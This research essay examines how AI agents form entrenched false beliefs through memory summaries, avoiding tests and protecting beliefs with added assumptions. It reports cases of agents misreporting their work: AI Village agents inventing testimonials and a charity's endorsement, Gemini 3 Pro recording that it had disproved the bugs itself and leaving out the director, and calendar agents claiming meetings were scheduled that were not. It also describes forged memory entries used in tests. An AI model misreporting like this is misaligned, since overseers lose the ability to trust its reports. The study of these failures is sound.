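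The prediction-error account explains this better because it allows one early misjudgement to have lasting effects, as with the man who overrated his neighbour's hostile look. An agent that double-counted evidence for three sessions and then stopped would still be 80% confident after a successful export, and someone who tested its reasoning that day would find nothing wrong.

The brain may avoid such mistakes by keeping track of what it has caused. When a person moves, the motor system sends a copy of the command to the sensory areas, which can then discount the resulting sensations. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. Ortega and colleagues compare the mechanism to treating one's actions as interventions. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* describes a theory that patients with schizophrenia attribute their own actions to someone else when this mechanism fails.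 The closest equivalent for an agent would be a label on each note that records its source and whether the agent has already counted it, though this would help only if the agent used the label. Deleting the note would be enough if the agent no longer double-counted, but an agent that still did could rebuild the belief from the next misspelt file name.

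## What summaries and memory files do to evidence

An agent that rereads its notes can count one failure several times. Summarisation creates the opposite risk, that evidence never reaches the notes. A model that shortens a long transcript to a few lines has to discard almost everything in it, sometimes including the reasons to doubt what it keeps.

Suppose the sales agent calls its export tool 40 times in a week. One call fails because the agent misspelt a file name, and the agent remarks that the tool may be faulty. The other 39 calls succeed. At the end of the week, the agent summarises its record as "the export tool is broken".

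### What the note leaves out

The note doesn't show that the claim began as a guess, and an engineer's report of a real fault could have produced the same sentence. The word "may" is also missing. In a similar example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a user tells an agent that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", the memory system stores that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026, and a later step gives Alice access she never had. Kwon calls an entry falsely confident if it has lost its hedge or attribution, and uncorrectable if it has lost the basis for checking it.

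In Kwon's sample of memory entries, 55% of those written from conversational hearsay were bad, compared with 7% of those written from business emails. But 27 of the 29 bad entries contained something the model had made up or inferred, as when "promoted" became "administrator". So a memory system can add false evidence as well as lose real evidence.

The sales agent's note also omits the 39 successful exports. They are easy to leave out because nothing went wrong, yet they are the best evidence that the tool works. A correction can also be lost if it arrives in a session that the memory never covers. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. An early remark described Alice as an administrator, but her access was later reduced to a viewer's rights. When the same session included news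 of the change, both products updated their records and the agent made no mistakes. Without that news, both kept the old claim with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each condition had only 16 requests, all constructed for the test.

Finally, the note omits the raw record, in this case the command with the misspelt name. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) shows why this matters with an arithmetic example. A model has to find the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. It wrongly prices the pens at $27 and gets a total of $55 instead of $46. Later, someone tells it that the pen step was wrong but doesn't give the right answer. The model can redo the sum if its memory contains the list of items, but if its memory contains only "the total is $55", it can't, however capable it is.

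Four of the eight models that Kwon tested repeated the wrong total when their memory note contained only the conclusion, though with an empty memory they answered that they didn't know. The other four declined to answer, but when they had to fill in a form with no option to abstain, as many software tools require, they entered the wrong total between 72% and 100% of the time. Padding the note with irrelevant text didn't help, so the problem was what the note contained rather than its length.

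### A certainty that no evidence can move

A single failed export makes it about 21% probable that the tool is broken. If the agent stores the claim as certain, Bayes' rule can no longer correct it. A broken tool succeeds on 10% of calls and a working one on 82%, so after a successful export the new probability is

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.82 \times 0} = 1$$

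The agent has assigned zero probability to the tool working. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so even a thousand successes would not change the agent's belief. It would have to explain each PDF in some other way, for instance by supposing that its colleagues have a different version of the tool.

Recording even a little doubt lets later evidence change the belief. If the agent had stored a probability of 99%, one successful export would lower it to 92%, a second to 60% and a third to 15%.

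How firmly an agent believes a sentence in its memory file depends on how the model treats unqualified statements, because the sentence isn't itself a probability of 1. Kwon tested this by putting a false claim about Alice's rights into the memory of an agent that controlled access to a system, varying only the claim's wording. The table gives the percentage of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

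| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, from a forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
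| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models responded to how confident the claim sounded and mostly ignored where it came from. Sonnet usually noted in its explanations that "reportedly" was weak evidence, but still granted the requests. This suggests that recording provenance isn't enough to prevent false beliefs, since an agent might accurately record that a claim is hearsay and still act on it.

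Warnings had mixed effects. When Kwon labeled a confident entry from mem0 "unverified", wrongful approvals fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped them almost completely, but only because the agents referred nearly everything to a human, even when the memory was right. Instructing the memory-writing model to preserve the speaker's doubt worked better. Wrongful approvals fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the speaker had made with confidence.

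However, doubt expressed in a sentence may be lost when the text is next shortened. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 uncertain claims in two ways, with the doubt either in a labelled field, such as "certainty: rumour", or in brackets after the claim. A model then had to compress each claim and other notes to a total of as few as 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt 30% of the time when it was in a field and 14% when it was in brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% and 41% of the time, respectively.

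A separate label is more likely to survive compression, but an agent is more likely to heed doubt that is part of the claim. The compression study measured only whether another model could tell that the stored claim was uncertain, not whether an agent would act differently because of it.

### The tea that wasn't in the game

In Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project by the independent developer Joel Zhang, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to complete the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, the program replaced the record of the model's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini checked the same context for mistakes and hallucinations.

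At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to give him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Several times Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that it needed the TEA, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

This belief came from training, not from a bad summary, so clearing the memory would probably not have removed it for long. The model could have produced it again the next time it met the guard. In a second run, the model was instructed to play as if it were new to the game and to disregard what it knew. It then avoided several errors of this kind, although it may also have lost some useful knowledge. In the two-factor account, the new instructions acted on the source of the false idea, not on the model's ability to reject it.

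The memory probably also prolonged other false beliefs. False claims about the state of the game sometimes got into both the goals and the summary, a problem known as context poisoning, and could take a very long time to undo. The model would repeat the same false statement and pursue impossible goals. For example, it might plan to enter and leave a house to try to get a guard to move.

These claims may have been so persistent because the agent had several copies of them. If the agent corrects its summary but not its goals, the goals can reintroduce the claim into the next summary. The second instance of Gemini was meant to catch such errors, but it sometimes contributed to the fixations. It read the same context as the first, so a false summary could mislead both. These are anecdotes from a few runs, and nobody repeated the episodes with a different memory, so they don't show how much of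 the delay was due to the summaries.

### Three records from the AI Village

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes several stranger cases from the AI Village. OpenAI's o3 got stuck while setting up a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. When it had to create a personal website, it invented a man called Alex Doe. When it couldn't find data it needed, it wrote "synthetic" data into its memory.

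Tekofsky suspects that o3 forgot such details were invented as its memory was compressed, and reports that it did this often, whereas the other agents didn't have the habit. There are no counts, so compression is a plausible explanation but not an established one. If compression is the cause, losing one word from a note, such as "placeholder", can be enough to give an agent a false belief, even if it reasons well and nothing in the world misleads it.

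In the second case, the evidence stayed in memory, but the agent still didn't use it. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Village's Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had "read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also validated the tool, and that this counted as "social proof".

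The claim became stronger over dozens of emails. Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the charity had fully adopted it. Opus had correctly understood its own rejection but eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Yet Opus's memory, which was in every prompt it received, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof.

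Tekofsky compares this to doublethink, but the agents may not have believed what they wrote. In a later batch of emails promoting a puzzle game, they invented players and testimonials without any misleading message from Sonnet. They usually began accurately and started making things up after five to ten emails. This looks more like sales exaggeration than a mistaken belief. The Heifer case is therefore weak evidence of an entrenched false belief, but it does show that an agent can have contrary evidence in memory and still not act on it.

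In the third case, an agent recorded a false account of how it had been corrected. The Village's director told the agents that Gemini models were particularly prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro didn't accept this and asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. The volunteer couldn't, and the evidence pointed to the agent's own errors. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had rigorously disproved the bugs itself, and left out the director.

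The new note was right about the bugs, but it left out that the director's warning had proved reliable and that the agent had needed it. Both facts would help with the next mistake. On the prediction-error account, a source that has been right before should get more weight next time. An agent with this note has no reason to give the director more weight, and has some reason to trust its own diagnosis.

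### Does rewriting a belief make it stronger?

On the prediction-error account, recalling a belief can strengthen it, whereas rereading a file doesn't change its text. An agent might still become more confident by counting the note again as evidence or by rewriting it.

Rewriting a note tends to remove doubt rather than restore it, because once an agent has dropped the word "may", the note no longer shows that the claim was uncertain. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of preserving the doubt, the chance that it survives ten rewrites is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even a fairly careful agent would then turn most of its guesses into flat statements after ten rewrites. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, identifies the same risk for research findings, which can lose their hedges when an agent merges its notes, with no record of the change.

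In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated rewriting on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model wrote general lessons from the correct solutions, then used them when it tried the same puzzles again. It still solved every puzzle when it drew the lessons from all the solutions together, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round.

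Some of that fall could be luck, since the researchers had selected puzzles that the model happened to solve. They therefore ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The lessons always came from correct solutions, so rewriting them must have lowered accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. They also suggest that early lessons anchor later ones, so small errors build up. The problem also occurred with better models. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory on similar puzzles, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Keeping the original examples instead of general lessons worked about as well as the best alternatives, or better.

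The experiment shows that rewriting can make a memory less accurate. It doesn't show that rewriting strengthens a belief, because nobody measured how confident the model was in a bad lesson or how much evidence it would have taken to change it. Each update also introduced another puzzle, whereas the account of human memory requires only a reminder. A closer test would have an agent repeatedly rewrite one note without learning anything new, but nobody seems to have run it.

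### Memories designed to keep doubt

If flat notes are part of the problem, a memory that stores alternatives should help. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, built a system of this kind called BeliefMem. After several failed calls to a tool, it might store both "the tool is broken" and "the tool is temporarily limiting requests", each with a probability, and show both to the agent later. When a new observation supports a conclusion, its probability $p$ rises according to

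$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\left(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence. If $p$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.7, the new value is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. The value is capped at 0.99, so the system never stores a claim as certain.

These numbers aren't strictly probabilities, as the researchers acknowledge. A new conclusion enters the memory with a value between 0.7 and 0.9, so a single failed export would give "the tool is broken" at least 0.7 when the evidence supports about 0.21. The formula also doesn't prevent the same failure from being counted twice. A different rule makes correction easy by dropping a conclusion to 0.25, however high it was before, when an observation supports a competing one. One successful export would therefore undermine a false belief at once, but one misleading error could do the same to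 a true belief with a hundred observations behind it.

BeliefMem did well on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent completed 60% of tasks, compared with 54% for the best rival memory and 22% with no memory. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version of the memory | ALFWorld tasks completed | Score on questions about long conversations |
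|---|---|---|
| One conclusion for each subject | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| Several conclusions, no probabilities shown | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Full BeliefMem | 59.9% | 42.4 |

Keeping alternatives produced most of the gain in the household tasks, while showing the probabilities produced most of it in the conversations. But an agent can complete more tasks for many reasons, such as finding a useful memory more often, so these scores are weak evidence about entrenchment.

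In a separate test of correction, Liao and colleagues took 102 seriously wrong entries that ranked high in the memory while the right conclusion was missing from the top results. They gave the system ten observations drawn at random from a mixture of accurate and misleading ones. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many entries as a memory that held one conclusion per subject, and took 4.75 steps on average.

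An entry counted as corrected when the right conclusion ranked above the wrong one in a search of the memory. The test didn't check whether an agent changed its behaviour. It also supplied the observations, whereas an agent that believes its export tool is broken may never try it and so never see it work. The result is evidence that the stored text is easier to correct, which is necessary but not sufficient for making an agent less entrenched.

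*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the growing history with an explicit description of the current situation. Its system, PoS, lists the relevant objects, their states and their relations, and gives each state and relation a source and a confidence level. It also lists what the agent still has to find out or do. After each action, the agent proposes an update, and a checker looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with the evidence. The agent revises the update before storing it.

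PoS scored highest on all four benchmarks with all three models tested. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it completed 89% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63% when the model saw the full history. Without the checker, it completed 74%. The checker used the same model as the agent, so the improvement came from adding a step that made the system evaluate its beliefs. This is the most direct evidence that the software around a model can supply some of the judgement the model doesn't exercise on its own.

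The effect was much smaller on a test of medical diagnosis, where removing the checker lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Diagnosis depends on revising uncertain hypotheses, so one might have expected the checker to matter most there. Perhaps it is better at detecting contradictions, such as a microwave being both open and closed, than at detecting that a plausible diagnosis has too little support. The system also has a method for escaping what Luo and colleagues call belief trapping, but they use the term for an agent that is making no progress, whether or not it believes anything false. They didn't measure how long a false entry survived.

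Another approach is to detect false memories before they do harm. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a memory false if it misleads an agent in a new situation, even if everything in it is accurate. In one test, they gave a small Llama model a memory of six film reviews in which every positive review carried the mark "[!]". They then showed it a negative review with the same mark. A model that had learned to rely on the mark would call the review positive.

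Their method, FAME, doesn't wait for the answer. It measures how the model's internal activity changes when the question changes:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(b_i - a_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the memory. The researchers leave out each example in turn and record the activity at one layer of the model twice: $a_i$ when they ask the question from the missing example $i$, and $b_i$ when they ask the new question. If the activity should have moved towards "negative" but didn't, FAME flags a false memory. In other tests, such as when the model judges tweets instead of film reviews, the activity should stay about the same, and FAME flags a large shift.

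A standard measure of such a detector is how often it ranks a randomly chosen false memory above a sound one. Guessing would score 50%. FAME scored between 76% and 97% in the main tests, and between 72% and 86% on more realistic problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning. In some of the mathematics problems, more examples in memory made the model more likely to follow a misleading cue, which suggests that a larger memory can make this kind of error harder to correct.

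FAME identifies false memories but doesn't correct them. Its users also have to decide in advance whether the model should change its answer, and they need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In the study of entrenchment, FAME may be most useful for measurement. Researchers could, for example, store "the export tool is broken" in an agent's memory, tell the agent that an engineer has just repaired the tool, and see whether the agent's internal state changes before it replies.

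None of these three studies followed an agent through many sessions to measure how long it acted on a false belief. BeliefMem's correction test provides some evidence of less entrenchment in the memory itself. PoS improved task scores, and FAME improved detection.

### Is the summary a second factor?

Summarisation can stop an agent from rejecting a false belief, as the second factor does in a patient, even if the agent's model reasons well. A model that reads "the export tool is broken" and can't see the 39 successes has no reason to reject the note. Testing the model on its own would not reveal the problem.

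But the note is also misleading data, which would make summarisation a cause of the first factor. This explanation fits o3's placeholders better, since an invented name without its label is a false record. Fresh evidence can help distinguish the two explanations. A person with the Capgras delusion keeps the belief even after hearing the testimony of friends. But when Kwon gave three models both the false memory about Alice and a reliable directory that listed her correctly, they made no wrongful approvals. The models could still use evidence when they had it, even though the memory had deprived them of it.

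Summarisation is more like a second factor when evidence keeps arriving and the summaries keep omitting it. Suppose the sales agent sees several successful exports every week and begins to doubt its note that the tool is broken, but each weekly summary records only failures. On Monday it reads that the tool is broken and believes it again. The patient AR, whose delusion returned two hours after ice water had relieved it, also seemed to revise a belief but could not keep the revision. In the agent, however, the fault would lie in the summarisation process, which an engineer could replace.

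Replacing the rewritten memory with the original conversation may not be enough. When Kwon stored the conversation word for word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped wrongly approving requests, even though it was given no warning, and it still granted legitimate ones. The other four models still wrongly approved 72% of requests, the same rate as with the rewritten memory. Their mistake was perhaps understandable, because the original remark was that a user had "noted" Alice's promotion, which is only a faint sign of doubt. But Sonnet avoided the mistake with the same text.

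## Beliefs that keep an agent from testing them

An agent that believes its export tool is broken has an obvious reason to stop using it. There are then no successful exports for a weekly summary to leave out, and the belief lasts because the agent never gets evidence against it. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with how the agent evaluates beliefs. It also doesn't require the strange experience in Maher's one-factor account, since an ordinary error message is enough to start the belief.

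### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this mechanism in people and organisations. They proposed that ordinary learning can produce the reluctance to take risks or to change that observers often attribute to a trait, such as a dislike of uncertainty. Anyone who repeats what worked and avoids what failed will be biased against options that at first looked worse than they were. The hot stove effect is named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold.

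Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains why underestimates tend to persist. Someone who overrates an option chooses it again, is disappointed, and corrects the estimate, while someone who underrates it avoids it and learns nothing more. The bias also appears when people keep choosing the option, but less often.

The sales agent's tool works, but 18% of calls fail because the agent makes mistakes. If the agent gives up for good after its first failure, the probability that it abandons the tool within 20 uses is

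$$1 - 0.82^{20} \approx 0.98$$

So about 98 out of 100 such agents would end up avoiding a tool that works. The opposite mistake, trusting a broken tool, rarely lasts. A broken tool works on only 10% of calls, so only one agent in a thousand would still be using it after three calls.

Suppose the agent instead tries the tool once in each of the next three sessions and deletes its note if any call succeeds. The false note then survives only if all three calls fail, which has a probability of 0.18³, or about 0.6%. The same rule would delete a true note 27% of the time, but the agent would write it again after the next failed export.

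This calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent. If it saved the misspelt file name in a script, every retry would fail in the same way and seem to confirm that the tool is broken. If the agent then records simply that the tool is broken, it loses the possibility that the fault is temporary, which was the best reason to try again. The memory system of Liao and colleagues can keep that possibility.

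### Would a good reasoner give up?

After one failure, the probability that the tool is broken is 21%, so the next call has a 67% chance of success. Whether to try again also depends on how much time a success saves and a failure wastes. Suppose a successful export saves the agent two minutes compared with pasting the table by hand, and a failed one wastes five. Trying an export then saves about half a minute on average before any failure, but loses 0.31 minutes on average after one. An agent that follows Bayes' rule perfectly but thinks only about today's report would therefore use the tool at first and stop after one failure.

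If the agent expected even one more report, stopping would be a mistake. A successful retry would make the tool worth using next week, and the average benefit of 0.39 minutes is greater than the time lost by trying. The agent weighs the evidence correctly but doesn't plan far enough ahead.

An agent that avoids an export tool after a failure may still believe that the tool probably works. That belief isn't false, even though the agent never tests it. To end up with an entrenched false belief, the agent also has to become too confident, for instance by writing "the export tool is broken" or by counting the failure again whenever it reads the note. Avoidance can explain why a false belief lasts, but not why the agent was so sure of it.

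Some evidence suggests that a tight limit on checks makes agents less likely to verify their notes. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) cites a study by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes that contained an outdated rule. The agents rarely looked up the original record when they could make only two checks, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they could make four.

### Thirteen agents on an island

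*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, is the closest thing to an observational study of how such beliefs develop. The researchers put thirteen agents on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. Each agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers told each agent that it was curious and easily bored, but gave it no task. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and the agent could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects.

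Every hour, the software started a new session and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived. They included a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. In the knowledge file, the agent was supposed to separate what it had verified from what it suspected, and to rewrite any belief that turned out to be false.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour on each of four tasks and compared the results with those of thirteen novices, agents that had no notes. Experience generally helped. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two novices. Experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, the highest point on the island, while novices averaged 3.5. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two experienced agents got no higher than four blocks, and every novice built higher than that.

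Agent 7 was one of the weakest tower builders. Its notes included a false claim that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably, and an instruction to throw them instead. One novice had several placements rejected at first, but the command worked once the novice got the position right. Agent 7 may have drawn its conclusion from similar failures.

To find out whether the note was the cause, the researchers erased every mention of the belief from a copy of Agent 7's memory. They ran the original and the edited copy five times each on all four tasks. The edited copy built significantly taller towers by a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which uses the ranks of all the scores to test whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. With five runs on each side and no ties, the difference reaches the 5% level only if the edited copy's tower is taller in at least 23 of the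 25 possible pairings.

This is good evidence that the belief lowered Agent 7's score, but all ten runs tested one agent's memory, rather than ten beliefs that different agents had acquired independently. The researchers also chose which agents to edit and made twelve comparisons (three agents on four tasks), so one could have been significant by chance. The experiment doesn't show why the belief lasted. Plausibly, the agent avoided testing it, because an agent that followed the advice to throw blocks would stop placing them.

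Agent 12 is a clearer case of avoidance. It recorded as "verified" that jumping raised it by about 0.02 metres and was "useless for climbing real obstacles". Later it added, "Jump barely registers. Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas." A jump actually lifts an agent by more than six metres, so Agent 12 may have measured its height just before take-off or after landing. The other twelve agents all recorded that they could reach platforms by jumping while moving. Agent 12 never reached one, either in its thirty hours or in the tasks afterwards. It spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures on the ground.

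The test that Agent 12 avoided would have taken seconds and risked almost nothing, since the island reset every hour. Cloos and colleagues didn't erase the agent's notes, so we can't be sure that the notes kept it on the ground. It might have stayed there because it preferred drawing.

Agent 9 had similarly recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it later got rid of the note. While trying to reach the Spire, it tried placing the rock again from a greater height, and this time the rock stayed in place. It then used the rock as a step and got to the top. The two agents probably differed because Agent 9 had a goal that its belief ruled out, whereas Agent 12 could make its drawings without leaving the ground. The sales agent is more like Agent 12, because it can always paste its table into an email.

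A mistake by Agent 10 shows the other half of Denrell's asymmetry. The agent recorded that it had mastered juggling two blocks and built a monument to celebrate. Because it thought it could juggle, it tried a longer run. Its program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent realised that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go, and it cancelled the record.

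### Using a tool without testing it

Agent 10 found its mistake because the timing was impossible. An agent that can't see its failures can act on a false belief repeatedly without learning that it is false.

Xu and colleagues tested this with six models and simple calendar, task and mail programs. After an agent successfully completed a task, the researchers silently changed one detail of the program and gave the agent a similar task. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent's prompt contained the new definition, but the agent still used the old name. The calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it saved an event with no participants. The agent reported that it had scheduled the meeting.

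When the documentation fully explained the change, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, and those with outdated experience in 26–49%. No more than 6% of the experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting. In another version of the experiment, success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Unlike Agent 12, these agents had good reason for their beliefs when they formed them. But their past success led them to stop checking, much as past failure did for Agent 12.

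### When an added assumption absorbs the test

Even seeing the result of a test may not correct a false belief. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, points out that a belief predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions. If the observation doesn't fit, the person can give up an assumption instead of the belief.

Suppose the sales agent believes that the export tool is broken, and then sees a PDF that a colleague exported this morning. The PDF contradicts the belief only if the colleague uses the same version of the tool. Let $h$ be the belief, $a$ the assumption that the versions are the same, and $d$ the PDF. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

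$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)} \times P(h)$$

This example assumes that the PDF would be impossible if the tool were broken and the versions were the same, and certain otherwise. If the agent is 90% sure that the tool is broken and 99% sure that the versions are the same, the PDF lowers its confidence that the tool is broken to 8%. If it is 60% sure that the versions are the same, its confidence falls only to 78%.

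More PDFs from the same colleague, even a hundred, would then leave the agent's confidence at 78%. The agent has already concluded that if its own tool is broken, the colleague must have a different version, so $P(a \mid h)$ is now zero and the fraction equals one. But if the agent exported a PDF itself, the colleague's version would be irrelevant, and the agent's confidence would drop from 78% to 31%.

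None of this requires an error of reasoning, as Gershman emphasises. Uranus, discovered in 1781, troubled astronomers because it didn't move quite as Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and a year later astronomers found the planet, Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. He died believing in Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

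Gershman doesn't claim people are always this rational, and acknowledges that wishful thinking could explain many of the same cases. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to measure a person's beliefs and assumptions independently, which nobody had done systematically as of 2018.

AI agents protected a belief in this way in an experiment with computer puzzles. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the player frees boards by moving screws between holes. If the player fills every spare hole without freeing a board, the level becomes impossible. The game then rejects every further move without showing that the level can't be won.

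The researchers put GPT-5.6 Sol into 24 such dead ends, and it recovered in only eight. In two thirds of the runs, it explained the rejected moves as execution errors, such as missed clicks, and tried other targets. Each rejected move could have shown the model that the level was no longer playable, but it blamed its clicks instead. This assumption is sensible in most programs, where a rejected action often does mean a missed click.

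When the researchers added a true statement that the board required recovery, Sol blamed its clicks in only three runs and recovered in 23. This suggests that it could judge the evidence once it had the right explanation, although the statement was also close to an instruction. In another game, no model recovered even with this help.

The agents also saved the mistaken explanation to memory. Zhang and colleagues had agents summarise failed attempts before trying again. All 24 summaries attributed the failures to execution or missing observations, and none mentioned that the holes had run out. Of all the retries, with or without a record of the earlier attempt, 79% reached exactly the same dead end.

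### What forced retesting should do

If an agent keeps a false belief because it avoids testing it, forcing a retest should be enough to correct the belief. The two-factor account predicts that it won't be, because an agent with impaired evaluation would see the export succeed and still keep its belief. An agent with unimpaired evaluation would recover under either account, but the two-factor account doesn't explain why such an agent would have an entrenched belief in the first place.

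An experimenter could have the software run one export at the start of every session and show the agent the result. The experimenter would need to measure how quickly the agent recovers, because an agent that evaluates evidence poorly might still recover eventually. After two successes, an agent that was 97% sure the tool was broken should think it probably works. If the agent needs ten, avoiding the tool doesn't fully explain why its false belief lasted.

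In the nearest existing test, Xu and colleagues instructed agents with outdated experience to read back what the program had stored and correct any mismatch. Success rose from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete, and from 23% to 69% when it wasn't. The agents still made the old mistake first, then noticed and fixed it. This took more than twice as many calls to the model as the same tasks when nothing had changed, so designers might not require this check.

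The instruction told agents to look for mismatches and correct them, so it did more than force a test. In a version that only forced the test, the program returned the stored record after every change, and success rose from 45% to 79%. Most of the agents needed only to see the result. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake and didn't act on it. The agent either didn't notice the mistake or noticed it and failed to draw the conclusion, and only the latter would resemble a second factor.

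These experiments lasted for a task or two, and Xu and colleagues measured whether the agent completed the task, not whether it corrected its notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery after diagnostics may be an example of a long-running agent giving up a false belief. A more direct test would be to load Agent 12's memory files and make the agent jump and move onto a low platform. It has to include both actions, because another jump on the spot, measured the same way, would only confirm the note.

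If Agent 12 then deleted its note and began to climb, avoidance would be enough to explain the belief. If it instead wrote that this platform was unusually low, the researchers could have it jump onto a higher one. A good reasoner who had relied on the platform being low should then give up the belief. An agent that found a new excuse for every platform would be much better evidence for the two-factor account.

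## Whether models evaluate their own beliefs badly

If Agent 12 found an excuse for every platform it ended up on, the fault would probably lie in how it judges claims. An agent's version of the human second factor, impaired belief evaluation, would have to operate while contrary evidence, such as a successful export, is in the context window, because an agent that never sees that evidence has nothing to evaluate.

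Suppose the sales agent reads a log of 39 successful exports and still keeps its note that the tool is broken. At least three faults could explain this:

1. The model can't evaluate the claim. It would get the answer wrong even in a fresh conversation that contained only the log and the question.
2. The model can evaluate the claim but doesn't. It would answer correctly if someone asked, but while compiling its report it reads the log and goes on pasting tables.
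3. The model is lenient with its own claims. It would reject the same note if another agent had written it.

Leniency is a special case of an unused ability, in which the model can evaluate a claim but whether it does depends on who wrote it. A model that can't evaluate claims needs better training, whereas a prompt or a separate checking step might be enough for one that can but doesn't. Leniency might disappear if the software hid who wrote the note.

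### An evaluator that never saw anything impossible

The closest existing use of the two-factor idea in AI is in planning agents, which learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds and aren't language models. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) divides planning between a generator, which proposes situations for the agent to aim for, and an evaluator, which estimates whether the agent can reach them. The paper compares these to the brain's systems for forming and evaluating beliefs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines delusions as obviously false beliefs that an agent cannot reject.

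In one game, the player must find a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster. About 3% of the generator's proposals were situations that can't exist, such as a map with no player on it. Another 5% or so were situations the player couldn't reach, such as not having the sword after picking it up, since the player can't drop it. Agents that accepted these proposals planned routes through those situations.

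The evaluator learns to estimate $D(s, g)$, the number of steps from the current situation $s$ to the target $g$. After each move, to a new situation $s'$, it updates its estimate:

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g)$$

The distance is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the game ends elsewhere. The estimate for an impossible target keeps growing because no path brings it down to zero.

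Evaluators can also fail, because they are usually trained only on targets taken from situations that the agent actually reached. They never learn to recognize an impossible target, so they may judge one to be reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a quarter of the training targets from the generator's proposals and another quarter from other attempts at the same task. With the new evaluator, agents made fewer plans that relied on impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar maps.

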